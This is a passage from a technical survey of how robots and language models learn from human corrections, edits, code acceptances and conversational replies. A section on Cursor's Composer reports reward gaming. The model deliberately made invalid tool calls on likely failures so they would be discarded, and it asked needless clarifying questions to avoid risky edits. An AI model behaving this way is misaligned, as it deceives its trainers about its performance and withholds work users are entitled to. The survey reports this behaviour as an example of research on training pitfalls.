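In simulations with 20-stop routes, the version that multiplies each update by the number of repairs required the least effort from the expert. On the Yahoo search data, the ordinary perceptron did better. The first few rankings needed many repairs, which made the other version change its weights so much that later, smaller corrections took a long time to fine-tune them. Limiting the expert to between 5 and 15 repairs per ranking removed most of the difference. The algorithms that changed the weights enough to satisfy each new correction in full did worst overall, because they overreacted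 to noise.

### When the robot lacks the right feature

No update to the weights can help if the features leave out what the person cares about. Suppose a travel planner's only feature is whether an activity is indoors. In winter, a user replaces Central Park with the Museum of Modern Art. In summer, the same user makes the opposite swap. The first correction requires a positive weight on indoor activities and the second a negative one, so no weight fits both.

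*Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2016) uses such contradictions to decide when to ask for a reason. The system stores every comparison and checks whether any set of weights agrees with all of them. If none does, it asks the user why the latest correction is an improvement. The user might answer, "I prefer indoor activities during winter." The system adds this as a new feature with a weight of zero and continues with the usual update. Weights of −1 on indoor activities and +2 on indoor activities in winter now fit both corrections.

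Missing features affect regret in the same way as slack. Write ν for the part of the user's improvement that comes from features the system doesn't have yet. The bound becomes

REG ≤ 2R‖w⋆‖/(α√T) + (average of ξ + ν)/α

If ν persists, the bound stays above zero no matter how much data arrives. Unlike ordinary errors, though, ν can shrink when the system asks a question.

In a test with simulated users and 50 relevant features, the system started with two features and reached zero median loss after 41 rounds, when it had about 30. A learner that had all 50 from the start needed 11 rounds. Learners with a fixed set of 80% of the features or fewer never reached zero median loss. On a trip-planning task, the system had about 20 features after 50 rounds and performed about as well as a learner with 75.

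The simulated users could always name a relevant reason, which real people may find harder. A mistaken correction can also produce a contradiction, so the system could ask for a reason every time. Teso and colleagues didn't see this happen in their tests, and a more elaborate check that allowed for noise didn't help.

A robot can also respond to a missing feature by learning less. Suppose it knows only height and tilt, and someone pushes its arm around a laptop. If the push also lifts the arm, the robot will learn to carry everything higher. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that the robot estimate how well its known features can explain a correction, and use that estimate to decide how much to learn from it. Tracking uncertainty about the weights isn't enough, because that only shows which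 known objective is most likely, not whether any of them is right.

People can describe a missing feature in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person tells a robot, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the existing features cover this instruction. If they don't, it writes code for a new one, such as distance to the laptop. It can also widen the feature to cover all electronics and remove features that no longer matter. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations, because the instruction doesn't specify how much each feature matters.

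The widening step is important. In simulated navigation tasks scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. The system with all three operations scored consistently higher than the other feature-editing methods. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot starts the exchange by explaining which feature it is unsure about, then asks for a corrective demonstration.

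### When a suggestion is only a guess

Someone who moves a waypoint can see the new path, but someone wearing an exoskeleton, a robotic frame that moves the legs, has to imagine how a faster walk would feel. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), in *POLAR*, a software toolbox for tuning robots to people's preferences, point out that a wearer may ask for a faster gait and then find it uncomfortable. They therefore recommend treating suggestions as noisier than choices between gaits the wearer has tried. They divide the difference in utility in the Bradley–Terry formula by a noise level, which is higher for suggestions than for choices and higher still for ratings. With a noise level of 2, for example, a difference of 1 gives a 62% chance that the comparison is right, instead of the usual 73%. A single suggestion therefore changes the estimate less than a single choice does.

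Suggestions are still useful because they add information without another trial walk. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) introduced a method that combines them with choices, and *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) extended it to more than two gait settings at once. In the toolbox's simulations, results improved with each added type of feedback, but the user has to set the noise levels. One way to estimate these levels is to let wearers try the gaits they suggested and count how often they still prefer those gaits.

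### Deciding what to do with a correction

These remedies can conflict. A contradiction might call for a new feature, a smaller update or no update at all. A builder could handle each correction as follows:

1. Ignore contact that barely changes the path or that the person immediately reverses.
2. Compare the features of the planned and corrected paths. If the path has clearly changed but the features haven't, ask for a reason, because an update would have no effect.
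3. If the features have changed, check whether some set of weights fits both this correction and the earlier ones. If so, update the weights. After a physical push, change only the feature that changed most.
4. If no weights fit, show the person both paths and ask which is better. Drop the correction if they now prefer the original.
5. If they stand by the correction, ask why and add the answer as a feature. Then refit the weights to all the stored comparisons.

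The check in step 3 has to tolerate some errors. If each comparison has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that twenty are all right is only 12%. The pattern of contradictions is more informative than whether any exist. Scattered ones are probably mistakes, but if a person usually pushes the arm down and always pushes it up and aside near a laptop, the robot probably needs a feature for the laptop.

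## Learning from edits to text and code

When someone edits a text that a language model has drafted, the system has both the draft and the edited version, and must choose how to interpret the edit. It can treat the edited version as an example to imitate. It can treat the pair as a comparison in which the edited version is better than the draft. Or it can measure how much the user changed and try to reduce that amount in future drafts.

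Suppose Tom asks a model for an email to a friend, and it writes, "Dear Anna, I hope this email finds you well. Are you free on Tuesday? Kind regards, Tom." Tom cuts this to "Hi Anna, are you free on Tuesday? Tom." Another day he gets the same draft but is in a hurry, so he only changes "Dear" to "Hi" before sending it.

| Reading | Full edit | Hurried edit |
|---|---|---|
| Model answer | Write the short, informal email | Write "Hi", then the rest of the stiff draft |
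| Comparison | The short email is better than the stiff one | "Hi" is better than "Dear" |
| Cost | 10 changes to 17 words, or 0.59 | 1 change to 17 words, or 0.06 |

After the full edit, all three readings are consistent. After the hurried one, a system that imitates the edited text learns to write a pleasantry Tom doesn't like, and a system that counts changes rates the draft as nearly perfect. Only the comparison is still correct, though it provides very little information.

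### How each reading changes the model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text y gives π(y | x), the probability that the model writes y in the context x. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to imitate edited texts, adjusts the model's weights to make those texts more probable. It doesn't use the drafts, so it ignores the editor's judgment about what was wrong with them, as Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*.

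Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both texts. It starts from the idea that the ideal model should write texts of high utility while staying close to the original model, π₀. A number β sets how strongly it should stay close. The ideal model is then

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(U(x, y)/β)

We can also read this formula backwards. Any trained model is ideal for some utility function, namely

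U(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + a constant that depends only on x

The constant cancels when we compare two texts for the same context. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(the user prefers ȳ to y) = σ(β log[π(ȳ | x)/π₀(ȳ | x)] − β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)])

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). DPO adjusts the weights to make the observed preferences as probable as possible under this formula, so it needs no separate model of utility. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the formula gives 50%. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of Tom's short email and halving that of the draft raises it only to 53%, so a single comparison can push the model a long way.

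DPO is closely related to the preference perceptron. If the logarithm of a text's probability were a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for the context, each DPO step would add a multiple of φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y) to the weights. The perceptron adds the same difference, but DPO's steps shrink as the model becomes more confident that ȳ is better than y.

The third reading needs a measure of how much the user changed. This is usually the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Tom's full edit takes one replacement and nine deletions. A system can train a second model to predict this distance for any text, then use reinforcement learning to steer the first model towards texts with a low predicted distance. Unlike a comparison, the distance is cardinal, but it measures editing effort rather than utility. Changing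 "Tuesday" to "Thursday" counts as one replacement, whether or not the wrong day would have made someone miss the meeting.

### Why partial repairs hurt imitation

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analysed all three readings in a paper from January 2026. Their main assumption is the balance equation. Write q(ȳ | x, y) for the probability that the user turns the draft y into ȳ, and π⋆ for the ideal model, with utility defined as minus the expected edit cost c. The equation is

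q(ȳ | x, y) / q(y | x, ȳ) = π⋆(ȳ | x) / π⋆(y | x)

Suppose the ideal model would write the short email nine times as often as the stiff one. Then a user who gets the stiff email is nine times as likely to change it into the short one as a user who gets the short email is to change it into the stiff one.

This leads to Bradley–Terry comparisons in a few steps. A log can contain this pair of emails for two reasons: the model wrote the stiff one and the user produced the short one, or the other way round. The odds in favour of the first are

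[π₀(y | x) · q(ȳ | x, y)] / [π₀(ȳ | x) · q(y | x, ȳ)]

By the balance equation, we can replace the ratio of the two q terms with π⋆(ȳ | x)/π⋆(y | x). Since π⋆ is π₀ multiplied by exp(−c/β) and rescaled, the original model's probabilities cancel, and the odds become

exp([c(x, y) − c(x, ȳ)]/β)

If the original model writes the stiff email four times as often as the short one, the odds are 4 × 9 = 36 to 1. For a given original model, the odds depend only on the difference in expected cost, as in the Bradley–Terry model. This justifies using DPO on edits, even though the user wrote one of the two texts and a model usually writes both texts in a DPO training pair.

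This is a strong assumption. Someone who often shortens stiff emails and never does the reverse violates it, because the ratio on the left would be infinite. Misra and colleagues also assume that, for any draft, the user produces the single best response with probability at least γ, which is higher for a thorough editor than for a hurried one.

Imitation teaches a model to write what users send, which may be far from what they would ideally send. Misra and colleagues prove that

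distance(edited texts, ideal) ≤ (1 − γ) · distance(drafts, ideal)

The distance here is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of texts. If the drafts are at a distance of 0.9 from the ideal and γ is 0.8, the edited texts are within 0.18 of it. If γ is 0.1, the bound guarantees only 0.81. More examples of half-repaired emails won't reduce this error, because they only teach the model to imitate such emails more accurately. Fresh edits to the retrained model's drafts would help. If the model imitated the edited texts perfectly each time, ten rounds of retraining would lower the bound on its distance from the ideal from 0.9 to 0.31, even with γ at 0.1.

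The guarantee for DPO doesn't contain γ, since a small repair is still a valid comparison. With enough data, the error can become as small as we like, but the amount needed can grow exponentially with how far the trained model may move from the original. It also depends on whether the edits cover the kinds of text the trained model might write. The cost reading has a guarantee too, which is best when edit costs are simple to predict and the original model already writes near-ideal texts fairly often.

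### Thorough and hurried users in simulation

To test this, Misra and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, write summaries and emails for a user simulated by a larger model, Qwen 3. The simulated user had hidden preferences that depended on the document's source, such as brief bullet points for one source and questions and answers for another. Llama had to infer these preferences from the user's edits. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy all the preferences for its source, while a "weak" user edited it to satisfy only a random subset.

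The researchers collected 20,000 edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails from each type of user. They then tested every trained model on 200 new documents, always with the strong user. The table shows the mean edit cost, which is the number of changed words divided by the length of the draft. It can exceed 1 because users may add words.

| Training method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
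|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Selection during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Some of these results fit the theory. On summaries, imitation cut the cost by almost half when trained on strong edits but barely reduced it when trained on weak ones. DPO did better than imitation with weak edits on both tasks, and on emails it did equally well with either user.

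But DPO also made summaries worse than no training when it learned from the strong user's edits, and the theory doesn't explain why fuller edits would do harm. Its advantage with weak edits nearly disappeared on summaries when a different language model played the user in the test, with DPO scoring 0.78 and imitation 0.77. Misra and colleagues didn't test the cost reading because it was too hard to implement.

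*Rethinking DPO* (2025) suggests why DPO can fail like this. The formula constrains only the gap between the probabilities of the two texts, so training can widen it by making the rejected text extremely unlikely, whatever happens to the preferred one. Both can then become less likely, which leaves more probability for texts that nobody wrote or chose. This may have happened here, since the models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the output.

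Uneven data can also mislead DPO. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. DPO ranked the best response first when all pairs were equally common, but made it the least likely when one pair appeared ten times as often as each of the others. Edits are likely to be uneven in this way, because users fix some faults far more often than others.

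The combined loss adds the imitation objective to the DPO objective, which penalizes any fall in the probability of the edited text. It led to by far the least editing on summaries, although Misra and colleagues have no theorem for it. On emails with weak edits, it did no better than an untrained model. They suspect that the weight on imitation, which they chose using held-out edits, didn't suit the test.

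### Choosing among trained models during use

Since no method won everywhere, Misra and colleagues also let the system choose while people use it. It keeps the three trained models and treats them as the options in a bandit problem, with the edit cost as the score. It tries each model once, then always uses the one with the lowest value of

average cost so far − a · √(log t / n)

where t is the current round, n is the number of times the system has used that model, and a sets how much it explores. Suppose that after 100 rounds one model has an average cost of 0.36 over 85 uses and another has 0.40 over 10 uses. With a = 0.1, their values are 0.337 and 0.332, so the system gives the second model another try. Its average could easily be bad luck after only 10 uses.

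Selection didn't have the lowest cost in any column of the table, because it spends some rounds on worse models, but it protects against a bad choice. Selection and the combined loss each fell 0.16 behind the best method in their worst settings, compared with 0.58 for imitation and 0.87 for DPO. Selection is more useful when the people who use a system may edit differently from those who supplied its training data.

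### A regret bound for any learner of comparisons

The comparison reading had already brought coactive learning to language models in 2024. The perceptron's guarantee assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, which is unrealistic for text. Tucker and colleagues removed this assumption with a bound that applies to any method for learning from pairs:

REG ≤ (average slack)/α + L/(αT)

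L is the learner's total loss over T rounds. In each round, the loss is the utility of the text the learner ranked lower minus the utility of the text it ranked higher, so the loss is negative when the ranking is correct and positive when it is wrong.

The system presents its highest-scoring text, so it must have ranked the draft above the edited version, and its loss in that round equals the amount by which the user improved the draft. Under the α-informative condition, the total improvement bounds the regret, as it did for the perceptron. For the preference perceptron, L is at most 2R‖w⋆‖√T, which recovers the original result. Nobody has a comparable bound on L for a large language model, so a designer can use the theorem to decide what to minimise, but it doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

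Tucker and colleagues' algorithm, CoRLL, draws several drafts from the model and shows the user the one whose probability has risen most relative to the original model. It then takes a DPO step on each batch of improvements, typically 64 per batch. Choosing from several drafts helps to meet the condition in the proof, because an edit reveals a mistake in the model's ranking only if the model ranked the draft above the user's version. In a small test, choosing from three drafts worked clearly better than using one, and choosing from nine added little more. The larger experiments used only one draft, to save computation.

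In those experiments, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts and act as a helpful assistant. An expert model, trained on human preference data for each task, simulated the user. For weak feedback, the expert wrote five responses and returned the worst one that still beat the draft. In another version, it rewrote only the last few tokens of the draft. CoRLL learned from both kinds of feedback, even when the expert changed only the last five tokens of a summary.

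The researchers then had the expert return its best response even when all five of its responses were worse than the draft. This happened more often as the model improved, until over 35% of the comparisons on summaries and over 45% on the assistant task were wrong. The model kept improving despite these errors, many of which were probably small because the expert returned its best attempt.

| GPT-4's preference for the trained model over the original | Summaries | Assistant |
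|---|---|---|
| Coactive feedback | 67% | 59% |
| Coactive feedback with errors | 67% | 59% |
| Dueling feedback without errors | 56% | 54% |

Only the coactive versions used the expert's own text, so part of their advantage may come from seeing examples from a better writer. Real users also supply text, but a hurried person who fixes a date offers less to learn from than an expert model that writes a whole new response.

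### Writing preferences down in words

Changing a model's weights for each user is expensive, and the user can't see what it has learned. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, instead had a language model describe each user's preferences in words. Their method, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. When a new request arrives, find the most similar past requests and the preferences recorded for them.
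2. Ask the language model to merge these into one description.
3. Write a draft with that description in the prompt.
4. If the user changes more than a set amount, ask the language model what preference would explain the edit, and store the answer.
5. If the user changes less than that, store the description that worked.

For Tom, the system might store the preference "short and informal, with no pleasantries", and would use it for emails to friends but not for a report to his manager.

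Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails with GPT-4 simulating the user, in the setting that Misra and colleagues later adapted. Over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. Matching preferences to contexts was essential. Methods that inferred a single description of the user's preferences for all documents did worse on summaries than no learning, because applying a preference for emojis from one kind of document to another spoils the second.

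CIPHER's descriptions of the user's preferences weren't always right. For film reviews, the simulated user wanted a question-and-answer format, but after 12 rounds CIPHER had recorded only a clear and concise style. It had found the right format by round 123. Putting the true preferences in the prompt would have cut the total edit distance to about a fifth of CIPHER's, so there was still much room for improvement.

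In a small check, three people edited 20 summaries according to preferences the researchers had assigned them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preferences. This supports the results, but it doesn't show whether CIPHER would discover people's own preferences.

A more recent system has users supply their own preferences. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for organising seminars that turns users' edits and decisions into written rules, email templates and conditions for when to stop and ask the user. If an organiser allows one speaker to appear on Zoom, the system records a rule for later requests. Ten people used it over two days with simulated speakers, and the researchers also tested it in three real deployments. Participants became more comfortable delegating tasks but still wanted control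 over unusual cases.

### What real edits contain

Most published studies of learning from edits use simulated users, including the main experiments by Tucker, Gao, Misra and their colleagues. Simulation lets researchers compare methods on identical users whose true preferences are known. It also removes difficulties that real editors cause. A simulated user bases its edits on the document and a fixed list of preferences, while a real one may know things that appear in neither. Simulated users can also edit too much. When GPT-4 played the user, it changed every draft, even the good ones, until Gao and colleagues had it first decide whether an edit was necessary.

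*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examines this last problem in medicine, where language models draft notes and clinicians correct them. Using 30,000 notes from a deployed product, it estimates that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. For example, a clinician might add a laboratory result that the model never received. A model that imitates such edits learns to invent plausible results. The other two readings have the same weakness, because they count the draft as worse for omitting something the model couldn't have known.

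Jeong and colleagues couldn't release the real edits, so they built a dataset in which a language model edited draft hospital summaries to match the ones clinicians had written. Training on the raw edits led three models to write summaries that covered more of what clinicians would include but were less faithful to the patient records. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

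The remedy was to split each edit into single changes, undo those that the records didn't support, and train on what remained. Nurse practitioners compared the trained models' summaries with the original model's for ten patients. The model trained on raw edits was less faithful to the records than the original for eight patients, while the one trained on filtered edits was at least as faithful as the original for nine. The filter's decisions about whether the records supported a change agreed with clinicians' only about 78% of the time for one of the models.

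Professionals routinely correct machine translations before publication, so translation is a large source of real edits. Berger and colleagues trained a language model on such corrections and found that training first by imitation and then with a combined objective worked best. The table shows an automatic quality score out of 100. The comparison method is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two texts.

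| Training method | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Comparisons only | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| Imitation only | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Imitation, then both together | 97.6 | 94.8 |

Before training, the model could already translate into German, but when asked for Russian, it often translated the instructions instead of the text. Comparisons alone couldn't fix this, because they can make the edited translation more likely than the draft, but if both are very unlikely to begin with, the model will still write something else. Imitation first makes good translations likely, and comparisons then refine them. Imitation also lets the model learn from drafts that the editor leaves unchanged, which provide no comparison. More than half of the Russian drafts were left unchanged.

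Edits also go out of date. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) had many corrections to the output of an older translation system at Amazon, but their new model's translations were already better overall than most of the corrected ones. The comparisons were still true and still showed where the new model fell short, for example in following the style guide. Yet on English to Hindi, plain DPO barely changed the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks, and training the model to imitate the corrections raised it by only about two percentage points.

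Their method lowers the probability of both old texts, but lowers that of the uncorrected one more. It also penalizes the model if its own translation becomes less likely, and limits how much the prediction of each token can change. None of these three parts achieved much alone, but together they raised the share of translations that passed by 14.9 points, and professional translators measured a gain of 13.8. Style improved, but accuracy fell by a few points. In coactive learning the problem doesn't arise in this form, because each correction responds to the current system's best attempt.

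### Accepted and rejected code

Code editors collect this kind of feedback on a very large scale. As a programmer types, the editor suggests the next few words or lines, and the programmer presses Tab to accept them or keeps typing. A rejected suggestion doesn't show what would have been better, so it is weaker evidence than an edit and closer to bandit feedback.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how their company trains its code editor on these reactions. In September 2025, the editor's suggestion model was handling over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

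0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion.

This kind of training needs reactions to the current model, because the calculation is valid only for suggestions made by that model. The company therefore released a new version and collected data on it every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and most of the benefit was fewer interruptions.

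Acceptance also depends on the person. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who had accepted more suggestions in the past tended to accept new ones more often, so the average acceptance rate can rise because different people are using the tool. Rejections also vary in meaning. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) separates explicit cancellations, such as pressing Escape, from cases where the developer keeps typing, because a cancellation is more likely to show annoyance.

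The code a programmer eventually writes contains more information than the rejection of a suggestion. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this code at the technology company Tencent. When the system makes a suggestion, it records the code before and after the cursor, then waits until the developer moves on. Whatever is then between those two pieces of code becomes the reference answer. Another language model cuts it down to the length of a sensible suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords.

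With 50,000 such examples, the acceptance rate among the company's own developers rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months, as the team refined the process. Among outside users, it rose from 25% to 38%. This imitation probably works well here because developers usually finish the few lines they are writing, which corresponds to a high γ. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may still be a quick workaround. As the model improves, more of its training examples could be worse than the code it would write itself.

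In March 2026, the company behind Cursor extended its approach from suggestions to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they turn users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In a controlled comparison, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

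The training also rewarded unwanted behaviour. Composer uses tools, for example to read files or run commands, and the team at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples didn't count against it. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second case, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose any reward for code it hadn't written. It would have edited less and less if the team hadn't noticed the decline and changed the reward.

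Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder to get away with among real users, who are trying to finish their work, than on a fixed benchmark. That is plausible for failures that users notice. But code can stay in a project because nobody has looked at it closely, and a measure of how long edits last would count that code as a success.

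## Learning from replies and reactions in conversation

When a user edits a chatbot's answer, the system can compare the edited version with its own. Most people who dislike an answer instead say what is wrong, rephrase their request, or leave.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain inflation, and it answers with three paragraphs on interest rates and the money supply. The person replies, "That's too complicated." This shows that the answer was poor, but it doesn't give the system a better one to compare it with. The person then adds that the explanation is for an eight-year-old, the chatbot writes four sentences about the price of sweets, and the person says thanks. The system can now compare the first answer with this better one.

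However, it improves on the first answer to a different request. Write x for "Explain inflation" and x′ for the same request with the child mentioned. The dialogue shows that

U(x′, ȳ) > U(x′, y)

The user's reply doesn't show that the second answer is better for the original question, U(x, ȳ) > U(x, y), and most people who ask about inflation would probably prefer the first. A system that learns the comparison for x will start using sweets to explain inflation to adults. Learning it only for x′, where the user mentions a child, is safe but gains little, because chatbots already simplify their answers in that case.

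| What the user leaves behind | What it suggests | Does it yield an improved object? |
|---|---|---|
| The same request in other words | The answer missed the point | Only if the next answer succeeds |
| "That's wrong" | The answer was poor | No |
| "It's for an eight-year-old" | What to change | Only once the chatbot has revised the answer |
| Thanks, or a heart | The answer was good enough | No, unless it follows a revision |
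| Silence | Almost nothing | No |

### A better answer to a changed request

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looks for feedback in users' replies in two large collections of real conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from a free service whose users agreed to share their logs. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback was common, especially in longer conversations, and most of it was negative. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback.

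Praise was rare, and the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised a chatbot for answering when it should have refused.

Finding feedback automatically was harder than finding it by hand. GPT-4o-mini, given examples to follow, detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any. Such labels are therefore quite noisy as training data.

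Liu and colleagues also measured how often a revision is an improvement. They took LMSYS conversations with a complaint and used a reward model, which predicts what answers people prefer, to compare the chatbot's first answer with its next one. The reward model scored the second answer higher 58% of the time when given the complaint, but 25% of the time when given only the original request. So the older chatbots in these logs often failed to fix the problem, and even their successful revisions often suited the original request less well.

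The researchers then trained two small models on 20,000 new answers from GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the chatbots in the logs. In one version, GPT-4o-mini was given the complaint and wrote an answer that addressed it. In the others, it got only the original request. The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench consists of 80 short, hand-written questions, each with a follow-up. WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users.

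| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To requests that led to complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To the same requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped on the short questions but hurt on the long ones. With LMSYS data, it again hurt both models on WildBench and helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench. Most of Mistral's large improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since training on that model's answers to random requests produced it too.

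Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training on past failures may help with easy tasks but not with much harder ones. Alternatively, WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. The second explanation fits the 25% figure well. The training pairs the revised answer with the original request, so the model learns to add things the request doesn't mention. These additions may be right when the request is vague, but are more likely to conflict with detailed instructions.

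### Where learning from replies has worked

An earlier experiment avoided this problem by using a task with a right answer. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), people played a game with a model that could see images. Both players saw the same ten abstract shapes, and the person had to describe three to five of them so that the model could select exactly those. The person might say "good", "try again" or "deselect the last one", or just describe the next shape.

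After each round of games, an untrained copy of the same model read the conversations and judged whether each reply approved of the selection before it. Moving on to the next shape counted as approval. The researchers left out selections that received no reply. They then trained the playing model to imitate the approved selections and used it in the next round.

Over six rounds, the share of games that the model completed rose from 31% to 82%. The original model still completed only 33% when the researchers brought it back for the last round, so the gain didn't come just from people getting better at the game. The experiment took 7,230 games and cost about $11,000.

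Learning from approval alone worked better than also penalising rejected selections. There are hundreds of possible selections, so ruling one out gives little information about which is right. Approval was also unusually reliable. When the model labelled a reply as positive, the player was satisfied or neutral over 90% of the time. Players couldn't finish a game until every selection was correct, so they had a reason to point out mistakes. In ordinary conversation, someone who changes the subject without pointing out a mistake may have given up rather than been satisfied.

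*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses complaints about responses to ordinary requests. It starts from 88,920 WildChat conversations that GPT-4 had labelled for satisfaction. About 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction, but in only 491 conversations the user went from dissatisfied to satisfied after a revision. Only these 491 directly supply a coactive comparison.

DRIFT trains on these pairs first. It then takes about 11,000 answers that drew complaints, shows the current model each complaint, and has it write a new answer to the original request. DPO trains the model to prefer the new answer to the old one. The updated model then writes new answers for the next round, so the preferred answers improve while the rejected ones stay the same.

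After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, the benchmark on which Liu and colleagues found that complaints did harm. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 55.1 to 58.3. The model improved by similar amounts when it wrote its new answers without seeing the complaints, so the gains didn't depend on what users had said.

DRIFT's gains may not have depended on the complaints. The rejected answers came from older versions of ChatGPT, and a newer model can often beat those whether or not anyone complained. In Liu and colleagues' LMSYS data, GPT-4o-mini's answers beat the old ones 88% of the time on random requests and 86% on requests that had led to complaints. DRIFT also worked about as well on a dataset with no real users, where GPT-4 had scored the answers. The missing test would use random old answers as the rejected ones.

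The few real comparisons seem to have been valuable. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers, the smaller model's length-corrected win rate rose from 39.7% to 42.7%. Training on the 491 pairs alone had already raised it to 42.1%.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) addresses the changed request by splitting each reply into separate points and sorting them into three groups. In the inflation example, "You've mixed up inflation and interest rates" is a Fix, because every good answer to the original request must get this right. "It's for an eight-year-old" is a Spec, a wish compatible with the request that other good answers needn't meet. "Now write me a poem" is Null, because it isn't about the answer.

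Each group has a different effect:

- **Fix** points change the model's default behaviour. A frozen copy of the model reads the old answer with the Fix points in view and predicts each next token. The trained model learns to make the same predictions without seeing the points, so nobody has to write a corrected answer.
- **Spec** points train a second component, which reads the request and the new answer and decides whether to leave the answer alone or suggest a refinement.
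- **Null** points have no effect.

In the real conversations, about 18% of the points were Fixes, 44% were Specs and 38% were Null. A method that treats every reply as a correction would therefore misread most of these points.

After training on 15,000 real examples, a model with 14 billion parameters improved by 3.8 points on a test of following instructions and by 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Its win rate against the answers in the logs rose by 1.1 points, and its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning didn't change. When Li and colleagues let the Specs change the default behaviour too, the instruction-following score fell from 69.7 to 67.6. When they trained the second component only on cases that needed a refinement, the score fell to 57.6, below the untrained model's 65.9, because the component kept altering answers that were already right.

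This supports the idea that complaints do harm when a system applies them too widely, although Li and colleagues didn't test on WildBench. The gains were also larger with simulated users, whose feedback was relevant, specific and actionable in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for real users.

### Hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which answers would get this reaction. The user approves of one answer without identifying a worse one, so a heart is closer to a bandit score than to a coactive comparison.

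Only about one answer in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers built a training set of a million answers and raised the share with hearts to 10%. They labelled the answers without hearts zero, which treats the lack of a heart as dislike, the mistake described in the section on bias.

The predictor was still good at comparing versions of the chatbot. Across ten earlier versions, none of which had been trained to earn hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to be active a week later, though this doesn't show that hearts caused them to return.

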